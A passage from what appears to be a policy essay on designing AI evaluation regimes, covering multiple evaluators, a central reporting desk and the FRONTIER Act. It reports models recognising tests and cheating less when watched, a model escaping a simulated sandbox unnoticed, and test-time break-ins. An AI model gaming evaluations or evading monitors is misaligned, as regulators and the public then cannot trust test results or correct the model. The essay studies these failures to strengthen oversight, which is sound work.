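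An AI evaluator can usually rerun a test, which makes this disagreement much easier to settle than one over an army massing on a border, where officials can't repeat the event. If the ability is real, a second team making 60 more attempts with A's setup would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack at least once. The case for several evaluators therefore depends partly on whether they have time to repeat the test and whether the developer has to let them.

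### What AI evaluators have in common

Developers are the first source of shared error, because they choose which version of a model evaluators receive, when they receive it, and with which tools. If a developer trains the model further before releasing it, every evaluator will have tested a different version from the one released. Compulsory access would help, because an agency could check that evaluators were testing the version the developer meant to release.

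Evaluators may also depend on the same contractor or benchmark. All four break-ins that Anthropic described in September happened in tests built by one partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

Models that recognize when they are being tested could mislead even evaluators who are otherwise independent of one another. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators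 were reading its reasoning.

Testing models from other countries does not avoid the problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how misleading the results are. In the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticizes the company for offering little or no estimate of how much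 this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

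Even so, a change like this could greatly affect whether evaluators catch cheating. Suppose three evaluators each give a model ten attempts. If it cheats in 34 percent of attempts, the chance that all three evaluators miss it is about 4 in a million. If it recognizes the test and cheats in only 7 percent, the chance rises to 11 percent, and at 1 percent it rises to 74 percent. More evaluators would still help because they would make more attempts, but they could easily mistake a model that cheats less when it recognizes a test for a safe one.

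Test awareness can also produce bad behavior. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes its target isn't real may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone. Officials therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that every model is worse than it looks.

Evaluators could use different kinds of evidence. One could test the model, another could read its internal states, and a third could examine records of ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. Examining those records requires access to customers' data and strict privacy rules. Evaluators could also repeat peralice's experiment by running the same test with and without a hint that it is a test. If the two results differed greatly, a clean result would deserve little trust.

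*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more shared failures. Safeguards that work independently on existing institutions may fail together when the thing they govern is far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee it. Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI with a role in government, but evaluators who rely on reading a model's reasoning already face a mild version of the problem. According to 凤凰网's report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve math problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes without writing down its steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

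In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox, where monitors checked a model's actions but not its reasoning, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

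### Few experts, more leaks and little time

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government team could assess frontier developers faster and more independently than a private industry starting from nothing, because there are only about five of them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing several private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. These arguments apply to different kinds of work. Inventing a test benefits from several groups trying different ideas, while one large team can efficiently run an established test on every new model.

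Splitting experts into small teams does the most damage when officials also require a majority of teams to agree. In the water plant example, one team with time for 30 attempts would miss the attack 21 percent of the time. Three teams with ten attempts each would also miss it 21 percent of the time if any one of them can raise the alarm, but 65 percent of the time if two of the three must find it.

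A single team may also have to stop testing. Britain's institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its August incident report and could not resume most of its testing until around October 1, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If it had been the world's only evaluator, nobody would have run those tests for much of that time.

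Each added evaluator could leak something, and the harm depends on what that evaluator holds. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model can leak the test or the answers, but one who holds the weights can leak the model, and nobody can undo that. Most evaluators could work through a restricted connection, and those who need the weights could use a single secure site.

Time is also limited. Three evaluators that each need ten days would use up the NSA program's whole 30-day window if they tested one after another, but testing at the same time would leave 20 days to compare results and repeat a test. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require the Commerce Department's center to evaluate models before release, but the center could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could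 release the model without a completed evaluation.

Reversing that default would hold back a model until the evaluators finish, which could let an agency block it indefinitely by doing nothing. A limited extension, such as 14 days when a sighting is still unresolved, would largely avoid both problems.

### Several evaluators and one desk

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a mixed design. It would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner article, the Obernolte-Trahan bill would have independent verifiers monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the Commerce Department's center at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could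 ask a court to block the release.

This gives the warning a second route if the center ignores it, because more than one attorney general could act. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The twice-yearly reporting schedule is a weakness, because a verifier who waited for the next report could be months late with a warning about a model that is 30 days from release.

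A faster version would give several evaluators compulsory access and require them to report any sighting to one desk within a day. The desk would pass A's setup to B or C to repeat the test, and would have to answer A in writing within a week. It could accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or extend the hold on the release. This would collect the evidence in one place and still let each evaluator make its own judgments.

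The desk's workload seems manageable. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, three evaluators test each one for ten dangerous abilities, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false sighting. The desk would receive about 30 false sightings a year, or one every 12 days. But about four in five harmless models would produce at least one, so holding back a model for weeks after every sighting would needlessly delay most releases. If a second team had to reproduce each sighting first, and its errors were independent of the first team's, only about 7 percent of harmless models would be held back.

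That rule could still suppress a correct warning. Model behavior varies between runs, and the second team might have the same blind spot or run too few tests. A should therefore be able to publish its disagreement with the desk, leaving out any instructions for an attack. If the desk alone decided what was too dangerous to print, it could hide criticism as well as secrets, so a judge or an inspector general should settle disputes. Developers should not be able to drop an evaluator for publishing. Khanna has called for whistleblower protections for AI engineers and researchers, which would give people inside the companies similar protection.

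Evaluators who can publish freely may exaggerate to get attention. The desk could discourage this by publishing each evaluator's record, including how many of its sightings other teams reproduced. Supporters of consolidation might still worry that public disagreement would confuse people. Such confusion matters less here than in a tornado, because most of the people who need to act are officials, developers and utility managers, who have time to read both sides.

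Betts would probably expect the desk's written answers to become a formality. After two years of false alarms, a tired official might send every evaluator the same letter. The government could check for this by having a developer train a model to have a hidden ability, which the evaluators and desk would handle without knowing that it was planted. Repeating the exercise a hundred times would show how often evaluators fail together and how often the desk dismisses a correct report. A planted ability may be easier to find than one that emerges on its own, so the exercise could show that the system fails but could not prove that it works.
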